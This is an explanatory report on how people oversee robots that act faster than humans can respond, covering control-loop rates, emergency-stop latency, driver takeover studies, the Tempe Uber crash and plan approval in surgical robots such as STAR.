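# Robots that act faster than people can respond: approved trajectories, divergence thresholds and plan invalidation

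## Why people cannot approve each movement

A robot moves by repeating a cycle many times a second: it reads its sensors, computes a command and sends the command to its motors. This cycle is called a control loop, and its rate is given in hertz, or cycles per second. In a growing number of robots, a learned policy does part of the computing. The policy is a trained model that turns sensor data, and often an instruction in words, into motion commands, and nobody has specified beforehand what it will do in a given situation. Most of what a robot does happens too fast for a person to approve each movement beforehand as a safeguard. However, a robot runs several loops at once, and the slowest leave time for a person to read and answer.

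### The layers and their rates

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) divides the usual robot design into three layers. The top layer is a task planner, often a large language or vision-language model, which picks the next subgoal, such as opening a drawer or fetching a cup. The middle layer is a learned policy that turns the subgoal into motion. Most such policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot actions. The bottom layer is a motor loop that keeps the joints on their targets, usually through explicit mathematics rather than learning.

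The layers of a robot's control system can run at very different rates. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a policy issues joint targets for the humanoid's whole body at 200 Hz. The bottom layer, a small neural network, handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. Figure doesn't give a rate for the reasoning layer above them, but *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that this layer ran at 7 to 9 Hz in the first Helix. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without help, a task that Figure counts as 61 actions. A person could plausibly read a list of the 61 actions, but at the stated rates the same four minutes contain about 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 cycles of the balance network.

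Boston Dynamics controls its Atlas humanoid at 30 Hz, but the policy does not compute afresh 30 times a second. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions: 48 of them, or 1.6 seconds' worth. The robot generally carries out 24, which takes 0.8 s, before the policy computes again. The number carried out is the execution horizon. (Layered systems usually run on fixed timescales; *RoboMATCH* (2026) adapts the horizon to the stage of the task.)

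Google's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is slower still. Hansen and Xu (2026) describe it in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* as a high-level brain that hands motor execution to whatever VLA the developer has connected. According to Google's developer documentation, *Robotics with streaming*, the service accepts at most one video frame per second. A frame alone does not prompt the model to reason, so Google suggests a "heartbeat", in which the developer's program sends the latest frame once a second with a short text that makes the model check whether the current step is going well.

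Robots do not always run at their stated rates. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) gives a target of 30 Hz for its arm but bench measurements of 18.5 to 19.9 Hz. At those measured rates, a chunk of ten actions lasts at least half a second instead of a third of a second. Rates also depend heavily on software. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for running NVIDIA's VLA on a robot's onboard computer, reports 8 Hz for the plain version and 25 Hz, about 40 ms per computation, after optimisation. Some loops run faster than 1 kHz. *Robotic Demands to On Board Data Processing* (2019) notes that the electronics driving each motor typically run at 20 to 100 kHz, but nobody proposes to review those loops.

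### What a reviewer would see at each layer

The research arm described in Franka Robotics (2025) has seven joints and a 1 kHz control interface. According to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the interface carries torque, position or velocity commands to the arm and returns measured joint data. A person reviewing this data would see a thousand rows of joint angles and torques each second, with nothing to show what the arm is holding or why. Franka Robotics requires each exchange, including network time, to finish within 1 ms. If a packet arrives late, the controller drops it and extrapolates the motion, and after 20 consecutive drops it stops the arm with an error. A supervisor who took one second to approve a command would miss 1,000 of these deadlines, and the controller would stop the arm after the first 20, just as it would if the network cable were broken.

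The middle layer is easier for a person to review, but its action chunks come too fast for a person to approve each one. Software can draw a chunk on a screen as a path, and a reviewer can tell fairly quickly whether the path runs through somebody's hand. Atlas, however, uses up its 24 actions in 0.8 s. If the robot waited one second for each approval, it would stand still for more than half of the time, and the reviewer would make 4,500 similar decisions for every hour of motion. The chunk also contains only poses for the hands, feet and torso, the turn of the neck and positions for the grippers. It doesn't include the force with which a hand will meet a shelf, or an object that rolls into the way after the policy has computed the chunk.

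Review at this layer does seem to help when the reviewer never tires. In Embo-Harness, an experiment reported by Qin and colleagues, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reviewed the actions that a VLA proposed. On 20 tasks with three trials each, 96.7% of attempts succeeded, against 90.0% when GPT-6 Astra acted alone and 58.3% when it chose at each step whether to act or to delegate. Review was also the slowest arrangement, at 14.8 minutes, against 10.5 when the model acted alone and 4.4 when it could delegate. In another study in the survey, the same model reviewed four proposed actions per call instead of one. The success rate did not fall (25.8% against 23.6%, on a hard simulated benchmark), and the model had to process nearly two thirds less text and images. So a reviewer may lose little by looking at somewhat longer stretches of motion. However, both studies measured task completion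 and did not count collisions or injuries.

Only the top layer runs slowly enough for people to approve each step. In Google's design, the planner calls functions declared by the developer, such as "navigate" with the name of a destination, and waits for the robot to finish each physical action before choosing the next. The developer's code carries out these calls and could easily include an approval step. But the reviewer would see only something like "navigate: kitchen", without the path, the speed, or how closely the robot will pass a person at the sink.

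*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents in general. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it, while a person who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The gap between plan and action is wider with physical machines, since one instruction can require different safe trajectories on two nominally identical devices. Mistakes are also more serious, because an operator can restore a software snapshot but has no comparable way to undo a spill or a blow.

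Some robots lack even a readable top layer. In Helix, the planner sends the policy a latent vector, a list of numbers that only the trained policy can interpret. According to Qin and colleagues, latent vectors carry more information than text, paths or waypoints but, unlike those formats, are opaque to monitoring by people and programs. A designer who wants human approval therefore has to choose a readable interface early on, which may reduce performance.

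### The time condition

Stopping a movement that has gone wrong is a different problem from approving it beforehand, because the machine must stop before harm occurs. Latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, has several parts in an emergency stop. A person or an automatic system must detect the fault and decide to act, the signal must reach the machine, and the motors or brakes must respond. The machine then needs time to come to rest.

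*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) gives an early version of this condition for people who work within reach of a robot arm. The model adds the times a person needs for perception, decision and hand movement. If the sum is longer than the time the arm needs to reach the person, the response comes too late. The sum ends when the hand reaches the stop button, so one must add the time the robot takes to brake. In the paper's pilot experiment, people hit the button after 0.25 to 0.4 s on average, but this is a favourable case because they were waiting for the arm to overrun its target.

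Let v be the speed of the machine, t the latency up to the moment when braking begins, a the deceleration and d the distance to the person. The machine stops in time if

vt + v²/2a < d

Here, vt is the distance the machine travels before it begins to brake, and v²/2a is its braking distance. Safety standards for robots that work beside people also add the distance the person moves towards the machine.

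The calculations below all use the same example. The tip of a robot arm moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². The motor loop runs at 1 kHz and the learned policy at 20 Hz, a rate the optimised GR00T model could reach. A human supervisor takes 1 s to start braking after a fault appears. The arm also has a guard, a component that can change or replace the learned policy's commands, which takes 50 ms. Once braking starts, the tip travels 1² / (2 × 5) = 0.1 m before it stops, whether the supervisor or the guard started the braking.

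| | Supervisor | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Latency before braking | 1 s | 0.05 s |
| Motor-loop cycles in that time | 1,000 | 50 |
| Policy computations in that time | 20 | 1 |
| Travel before braking | 1 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking distance | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Total travel | 1.1 m | 0.15 m |

Suppose a technician's hand lies in the path of the tip, 0.3 m away. Braking takes 0.1 m, which leaves 0.2 m, or 0.2 s at full speed, for everything that must happen before braking begins. The guard has 0.15 s to spare, but the supervisor is 0.8 s late. This shortfall is the latency gap, the amount by which the time a person needs to intervene exceeds the time the hazard allows. Better training would shrink the gap but not close it. Even the fastest average in the 1987 pilot, 0.25 s, would be 0.05 s too late, and those people only had to move a finger and knew what to look for.

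Replacing the human supervisor with the task planner would not help much. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is off by 0.96 s on average when locating a critical event in a video. This is a timing error, not a delay. It may be acceptable for pouring coffee, but a robot moving at 1 m/s travels nearly a metre in that time.

The stop command also has to take effect in the middle of a movement. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, the developers could send their policy a new instruction for its next chunk of actions, but they had not tested any way to interrupt a chunk halfway. An arm that finished its chunk before stopping would add up to a third of a second to t, or up to half a second at the rates measured on the bench.

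### Plans, envelopes and divergence

People who cannot approve movements one at a time can still approve several at once, in advance. Suppose the same arm has to carry a part across a bench. Its plan is the trajectory or list of steps it is to follow. The plan becomes an approved plan when a person or a checking process accepts it before the arm carries it out.

Any such approval rests on the assumptions that the bench is clear, the part has its usual weight and the arm keeps to its speed. The envelope turns these assumptions into limits on position, speed, force and time within which the plan remains approved. For this arm, the limits might be 5 cm on either side of the planned line, a top speed of 1 m/s, a maximum gripping force and a time limit of ten seconds from now.

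Divergence is a measured difference between the plan's assumptions or predictions and what is happening. For example, the arm's tip may be 2 cm off its planned line, or a box may be where the bench should be empty. A monitor measures divergence and raises an alarm but, unlike a guard, has no authority over the arm's commands. A divergence threshold is the amount of divergence that triggers a set response. One machine can have several thresholds, such as 2 cm for a warning, 3 cm for slower motion and 5 cm for a stop. Invalidation, the most drastic response, withdraws the plan's approval, after which the arm may not follow it.

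The arm then needs a failsafe trajectory, which is a motion, checked in advance, that takes it from wherever it is to a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm. Standing still is a safe state for most robot arms, but not for a humanoid in mid-stride, which would fall over, or for an arm that has just pinned somebody against the bench.

Five competing approaches aim to keep people safe when a machine acts faster than they can respond. The first keeps a person in a position to intervene during motion, because people recognise dangers that designers did not anticipate. The second has a person approve the plan before motion starts, when there is time to examine it properly. The third lets a verified guard overrule the AI, and keeps that guard simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do under stated assumptions. The fourth uses learned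 monitors, which supporters expect to detect problems that fixed rules miss. The fifth and oldest limits the machine's speed and force, so that it does little damage even if people respond late or not at all.

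## The case for a person who can intervene during motion

A technician standing next to a robot can respond to hazards that nobody foresaw when it was designed. She can tell that a colleague reaching under the gripper has dropped something and will probably reach again, or that a smell of burning is a reason to stop, even though the software has no rule for either. She can also explain afterwards what she did and take responsibility for it, which software cannot do. Supporters of this view want such a person to be able to stop the robot at any point while it is moving.

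Some evidence from roads supports having a person who can intervene during motion. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 moments at which drivers took back control from systems that steer and keep distance. They reviewed 749 dangerous cases on video. In 97 of these, a vehicle ahead was visible in the video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared there late or did not match them. The recordings do not show which component was at fault, but in each case a person ended up in control. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than a model of human braking predicted. However, the data include only takeovers, so they cannot show how often drivers should have stepped in but did not.

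### The tools

The oldest tool is the emergency stop, a red button that either cuts power to the motors immediately or brakes the machine first and then cuts power. It normally has its own wiring, so a fault in the AI does not disable it.

People who program robot arms need more than a button. They often drive the arm from point to point with a hand-held control (a teach pendant) while the robot records the positions. According to *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, the programmer may stand within the arm's reach during this work, with the usual safeguards inactive. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) reports that in 27 of 36 robot injuries in Sweden, the victim was adjusting, repairing or programming.

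Two measures make up for the missing safeguards. The first is a low speed, no more than 25 cm/s under the 1986 US standard. The second is an enabling switch, which the programmer must hold halfway down for the arm to move. The switch is designed to stop the arm if the programmer lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. Control Design's *Ergonomics and usability of pendant terminals for improved safety* lists several standards that cover these three-position switches.

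In an experimental self-driving car, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and watches the road. Some production cars drive themselves under limited conditions, during which the driver may look away, and issue a takeover request some seconds before those conditions end. Robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so they call a remote assistant, who sees the camera images and sends advice over the mobile network.

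A programmer who faints will let go of an enabling switch, which stops the arm, whereas an emergency stop works only after somebody notices the danger and presses it.

### How fast alert people stop a robot

In the 1980s, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) supported several experiments on how long this takes. The model by Helander and colleagues treats perception, decision and movement separately. Perception typically takes 50 to 200 ms, and longer if the arm is hard to see or the person is busy. For the hand movement, the model uses Fitts' law, under which the time grows with the distance to a target and shrinks with the target's size:

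T = I log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Here D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 ms. Reaching for a 2.5 cm button 30 cm away would take 0.26 to 0.44 s, which alone is longer than the 0.2 s available before braking in the running example.

Decisions can fail in a second way, because a person may see the movement and judge it harmless. The model therefore adds the probability of a late response to the probability of a wrong decision. It takes the decision from signal detection theory, which describes how an observer should separate real signals from noise. The best threshold for pressing the button is

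β = g(1 − p)/p

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous and g is the weight of decisions about safe movements relative to decisions about dangerous ones. β says how many times better the movement must fit the dangerous kind than the safe kind before pressing is worthwhile. Suppose g is 0.01. If one movement in a thousand is dangerous, β is about 10. In the pilot experiment, three of the 20 to 30 movements in each trial overran their target, and with p at 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.09. So a factory worker has good reason to wait for much stronger evidence than a volunteer in a laboratory, and waiting takes time. People adjust less than the formula recommends, so the real difference is probably smaller. On the other hand, Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can push the threshold too high.

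Another result from the pilot supports human intervention. When the arm moved at 15 cm/s, it travelled an average of 6 cm past its target before one of the nine men stopped it. At 45 cm/s, it travelled 10.9 cm. The overrun less than doubled when the speed tripled because people noticed the faster movement sooner.

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured only the hand movement. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 watched an industrial robot repeat a task while they held three fingers on a touch pad. When the arm moved erratically, they had to hit a stop button on a mock pendant. Collins wanted to know where the button should go, so the timer started only when the hand left the pad. The average time ranged from 0.110 s, for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant, to 0.169 s, for a half-inch button on its left side. These men had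 practised twenty stops and expected the robot to malfunction. Even so, the movement would take more than half of the 0.2 s in the example, and with the worst button it would leave 0.03 s for noticing and deciding, which is less time than perception alone takes.

A Japanese test from 1984 measured the whole response. Subjects pressed a button that should have raised the robot's arm, but the arm came forward instead, as if they had pressed the wrong one. The average response took 0.53 s. Adding two standard deviations, as a rough allowance for slow responders, gives 1.42 s. In that time, an arm moving at 14 cm/s, the teaching speed then recommended in Japan, would travel 20 cm. A worker's face comes about that close to the arm. At 25 cm/s, the arm would travel 36 cm. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, call the 25 cm/s limit "clearly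 arbitrary".

Helander and Karwan report that the Japanese subjects released a button they were already holding, but Helander and colleagues report in their conference paper that the subjects pressed a stop button. If the subjects only had to let go, the 0.53 s includes no time to reach for a button, and a person using an emergency stop would need longer. The test also included only eleven people, most of them students. Still, it makes the one second assumed for the supervisor in the running example look reasonable.

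Ordinary working conditions slow people's responses even more. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) had nine subjects watch for unexpected robot movements while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they responded when the other task was more demanding, when the movement began at the edge of their view, and when the light was dim (10 lux). Increasing the light above 100 lux made no difference. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* raises the concern that a busy technician may not notice the movement at all. Average reaction times exclude such cases because someone who never presses the button has no reaction time to record.

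### Touching the controls and understanding the traffic

A person at a stop button only has to press it, but a driver who takes over a moving car has to choose between braking and steering and know what is in the next lane. A hand on the wheel is therefore a poor measure of control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious once the steering angle passes 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. But a startled driver can jerk the wheel by more than 2 degrees, so passing that threshold doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation.

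Measured takeover times vary widely. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the mean ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s depending on the manufacturer. In an analysis of 520 cases from the research literature, study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an average of 2.72 s. The manufacturers' drivers were testing the cars and watching the road as part of their job, so their times are probably a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary driver would take over after watching video for half an hour. Averages are also misleading because the distributions have a long tail of slow drivers.

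In one experiment in the review, young drivers needed 2.58 s on average in light traffic and 3.52 s in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 s. Working out what the other cars were doing seems to have taken longer than dropping the conversation.

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' notice, but according to the review, at least one found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation after that time. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) gave 57 drivers in a simulator the same seven seconds' notice to steer around a crash ahead. Across 466 takeovers, drivers who understood the situation better responded sooner, especially in their reflexive movements. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the margin between what a driver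 can handle and what the task demands. How quickly a driver grabs the wheel is therefore a fairly poor guide to how well they steer afterwards.

On real roads, danger often peaks after the driver has taken over. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was neither turning, changing lanes nor stopping for a traffic light. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the switch-off. This delay reflects the time that braking needs to take effect and what the car ahead does. It is not a reaction time, because in about two thirds of takeovers with braking or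 steering the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

None of this shows that the takeovers did harm, since many of the gaps might have closed completely without them. But a test that stops timing when the driver takes control will often miss the most dangerous moment.

### The safety driver in Tempe

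On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was in the car to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 s before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between categories such as vehicle and bicycle, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path.

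The software determined 1.2 s before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the driver act. The warning sounded 0.2 s before impact. The driver had looked up about a second before the collision, after looking down for about five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 s before the car struck Herzberg and braked only afterwards.

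The NTSB's findings on the Uber crash support both sides of the debate over human intervention, though critics of intervention often cite the case. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It identified the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for doing little to counter complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars, and it switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

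So the person could have prevented the death, but the arrangement depended on her staying alert through many uneventful hours. We can learn little about that kind of work from Collins's laboratory, where twelve men expected a fault every few minutes.

The case also complicates the argument that a person can be held responsible for the outcome. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The term only partly fits the Tempe driver, because she chose to look at her phone. But Uber decided that she would sit there alone and that the warning would come so late. Whether a person in that position satisfies a legal duty of oversight is a separate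 question.

### Help from a distance

Robotaxi companies largely no longer rely on human reflexes. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, Waymo put the median one-way delay between car and remote assistant at about 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad. An image has to reach the assistant and a reply has to return, so the delay is 0.3 to 0.5 s plus the time the assistant takes to think. A car at 50 km/h travels 4 to 7 m in 0.3 to 0.5 s.

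Waymo therefore doesn't ask its assistants to prevent collisions. The car sends them a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and they answer it or propose a route. The car keeps driving itself and may reject the advice. This role suits people because they can recognise a policeman's improvised hand signals or a street party, and because a few seconds' delay does little harm.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time to help some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio works as long as cars need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many needed it at once. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars stood in the streets waiting for answers. An operator overseeing 43 robot arms could have the same problem if a software update made them all stop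 and request help at once.

### Slowing down, warning earlier and stopping by default

Supporters of human intervention can respond to the measured times by proposing to slow the machine. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* describes the worst accident as one in which the arm crushes a technician against a fixed object, and argues that a slow arm gives the technician time to reach the stop button first. In the running example, a supervisor who needs one second can protect a hand 0.3 m away if the arm moves at no more than 0.29 m/s, but each movement would then take more than three times as long. Slowing a robot does not always delay the work so much. In the experiment behind *Tortoise and the Hare Robot*, halving the top speed of a remotely driven robot cut collisions by 32% and lengthened the task by only 10%.

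How slowly a robot must move depends on who is watching it. Beauchamp's results led him to recommend 17 cm/s instead of 25 cm/s near robots without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the machine when the person lets go. People also tend to come closer to a slow robot. In a Japanese experiment that Helander and Karwan recount, students chose the shortest distance from an approaching arm that they considered safe. The median was 19.5 cm at 46 cm/s and 1.3 cm at 14 cm/s, so the fast arm would have needed 0.42 s to reach them and the slow one only 0.09 s. Helander and Karwan doubt that students in a laboratory behave like workers, and a factory can mark out a minimum distance, but the result suggests that people may stand close enough to a slower robot to lose much of the extra time they would have had to respond.

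The speed limit may also apply only to the tool at the end of the arm, so other parts can move faster. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, this can happen near a singularity, a position from which the arm has an unlimited number of ways to reach the next one. Several joints may then swing faster than the slow-speed limit while the tool stands still, usually with the programmer within reach.

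The second reply is to warn people earlier. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, hoped that warning devices and training would bring improvements. Liang, Calvert and van Lint compare driving experiments in which researchers recommended between 5 and 15 s of notice. On average, this left drivers 6 s beyond the 2.65 s they took to respond. But a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

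UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, builds on this approach. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 m in that time. The regulation relies on the driver to take over at the end of a motorway, for example. It can allow the driver ten seconds only because the car must keep driving in the meantime, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision threatens, such as when a pedestrian steps out.

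A more serious weakness of early warning is that a machine can give it only for hazards it can predict, such as roadworks on its map. The strongest reason for having a person there was to handle hazards that nobody had modelled, and for those the warning will come late or never, as in Tempe, where it came 0.2 s before the impact.

The third reply is to make stopping the default when the person does nothing. This is probably the best of the three, since a distracted or unconscious supervisor then causes a delay instead of an injury. The enabling switch and the stop under Regulation 157 both work this way. The switch also saves the 0.11 to 0.17 s that Collins measured for the hand movement, because the hand is already in place.

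Stopping by default requires a machine that can stop safely, and a humanoid in mid-stride can't. It also causes needless stops, and annoyed workers may try to bypass the switch. Most importantly, the default responds to the person's absence, not to the danger. If a programmer holds the switch while looking away, the arm keeps moving, and if it heads for her other hand, she still has to notice in time to stop it.

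## The case for approving the plan in advance

Supporters of approval in advance want people to judge the plan before the arm moves, when they can take as long as they want to study where it will go. A reviewer with ten minutes can look at the path from several angles, run it in simulation and ask a colleague about it. Once the arm is moving, a programmer who looks away may miss her only chance to stop it. The running example leaves 0.2 s before braking must begin, which is too short for any of the reviewer's checks.

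Surgeons already approve plans in advance for some machines. *Surgery 4.0* describes how a surgeon validates a plan for shaping a bone and matches it to the patient's anatomy, after which a robot mills the cavity for the implant under supervision. Lasers that correct eyesight run a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. Radiosurgery machines deliver a preplanned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. These targets hardly move relative to the plan, since bone is rigid, the docked eye stays in place and the skull encloses the brain. Approval in advance is harder to defend when the target can shift or change shape.

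### What an approval has to contain

Approving a plan can mean no more than clicking a button under a drawing of a path. A machine can enforce an approval only if it can measure each condition and compare it with a limit. For the example arm, which carries a part across a bench, the approval might look like this:

| Part of the approval | Example arm | Why the arm needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Path | A line across the bench, with a time for each point | The tolerances refer to it |
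| Tolerance in space | 5 cm on either side | No arm follows a line exactly |
| Tolerance in time | 0.1 s early or late | At 1 m/s, a tip that is 0.1 s late is 10 cm from where it should be |
| Speed and force limits | 1 m/s and a maximum gripping force | At 1.4 m/s, the braking distance doubles |
| Assumptions | The bench is clear and the part has its usual weight | The reviewer judged the path safe only under these conditions |
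| Expiry time | Ten seconds after approval | The bench may not stay clear |
| Way out | A checked stopping motion from every point on the path | The arm can't stop instantly |

Assumptions are the easiest part to leave vague. A person understands "the bench is clear", but a monitor needs a condition that a sensor can check, such as "the camera detects no object within 30 cm of the path". The expiry time limits how long the approval can rely on an earlier observation of the bench, but somebody can walk up to the bench within ten seconds.

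Reviewers can easily forget to check how the arm stops after a fault, because they hope it will never have to. With the 50 ms guard, the tip travels 15 cm from when a fault appears until it stops. If it leaves the path in that time, it enters space that the reviewer may never have looked at, so she has to approve that space too. The safe width of the tolerances has to be calculated separately.

### Sewing a moving intestine

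With the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a person approves the plan in advance even though the target moves. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used STAR to sew together the two ends of a cut small intestine through small openings in the abdomen. One robot arm held the sewing tool and another held the cameras. The intestine hung from threads inside the abdomen, moved with every breath and could change shape as the robot sewed.

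The operator first asks for a plan. A neural network follows fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue and detects the pause at the end of a breath, when the cameras can record the tissue's shape without blur. STAR then proposes two plans. One spaces the stitches evenly, 3 mm apart, and the other adds stitches in the corners, which are harder to seal. The software also predicts where the tool would collide with tissue and discards plans it classifies as unusable. The operator approves one of the remaining plans by selecting it.

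STAR moves to the first planned stitch and fires the needle during a pause in breathing. The tissue stays still for 1.14 s, and the needle takes 0.5 s to pass through it. A supervisor who needs one second to respond could not stop the needle in time. An assistant then clears the loose thread, and STAR pulls the stitch tight and takes a new image of the tissue.

If any marker has moved more than 3 mm since the first image, STAR alerts the operator that a new plan is needed, which the operator must also approve. Otherwise, it reports that the old plan is still usable and suggests continuing. The limit is based on the size of the tool. A shift of more than 3 mm is more than half of the tool's jaw, so the old plan would put stitches in the wrong place.

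*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises a guidance document for medical devices that splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. STAR generates the plans, the operator selects one, STAR carries it out, and the two share the monitoring.

Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel tissue. Each surgeon sewed one sample with hand-held laparoscopic instruments and one with a da Vinci, a robot whose every movement the surgeon controls. STAR sewed five samples. A moving stage imitated breathing, and the researchers pulled each sample into a new shape three times during the sewing.

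| | STAR | Surgeon with da Vinci | Surgeon with hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 min | 32 min | 51 min |

STAR was more consistent than the surgeons but much slower than the da Vinci. Planning and supervision took nearly 20 minutes per sample, and the researchers also kept the robot's speed low.

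In artificial tissue, STAR placed 83% of its 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt, without adjustment by the operator. The team's earlier system managed 57.8% on an easier task, in which the tissue was held still outside the body, and its operator had to monitor every sub-step. In four live pigs, STAR placed 66% of 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt. A surgeon who operated on a fifth pig by hand managed 57% of 21.

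The operator corrected the rest. When a stitch missed or caught only one of the two layers, the operator moved the tool slightly and repeated the stitch. The average correction was 3.1 mm on artificial tissue and 3.9 mm in the pigs, with a maximum of 8.2 mm. More than half of the corrections on artificial tissue were in corners. The 3 mm check could not prevent many of these errors because it only measured whether the tissue had moved. The tool could miss tissue that had stayed in place, for example when the tool bent under pressure at the opening in the abdomen. STAR had no sensor to detect whether both layers were in its jaw, so the operator had to check visually.

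In the live pigs, Saeidi and colleagues also made the operator approve firing the needle and fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch. When a mistake could injure an animal, they evidently did not think approving the plan was enough. Unlike a sewing robot, a robot that is balancing or catching a falling object can't wait for such extra approvals.

The surgical results are hard to judge from five animals. After a week, the tissue showed no observable difference in healing. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's withstood 1.2 psi, the highest pressure in the test, but STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi.

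### Surgery since STAR

More recent surgical robots often have no complete path for a surgeon to approve. In 2025, a Johns Hopkins robot that had learned from videos of operations performed a lengthy phase of a gallbladder removal without human help and responded to voice commands, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). *ImitateCholec*, a dataset for this kind of work, divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks and contains over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 operations on pig organs outside the body. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and the gallbladder robot, told Medical Design Briefs that the newer robot could notice a slightly misplaced clip and correct it without help. A robot that only followed an approved list of positions could not do this.

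In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy on live animals. They recorded surgeons' hand-held instruments during operations on four rabbits, trained the policy on 849 demonstrations from these recordings, and had it remove the appendix of four other rabbits. It succeeded in three, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

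In these operations, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to indicate the current phase to the policy (such as lifting or cutting) and could take control back at any moment, but nobody approved a path. The surgeon had to choose the phase because the software's estimate matched the surgeon's only 25% of the time.

Fixed conditions limited what the policy could do within a phase. It could switch on the electric cutting current only if its signal for it was strong enough twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, the system was armed and the operator's interlock permitted it. The robot would also abort if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point in the abdomen. The largest deviation under the policy's control was 0.84 mm. The conditions held, but one day's work on four animals is little evidence of how they would perform in a rare emergency.

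People could instead approve only the task and its limits, and let the machine plan the path. This weaker form of advance approval suits learned policies better, but the person no longer checks the motion itself.

Most surgical robots in hospitals are far less autonomous. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of cleared robots leave the surgeon in complete control, and 6% can carry out whole tasks under supervision. Removing a tumour autonomously is still difficult even in the laboratory. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously removed a complete tumour mass. According to the *Final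 Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), participants expected people to keep leading complex soft-tissue operations "for the foreseeable future".
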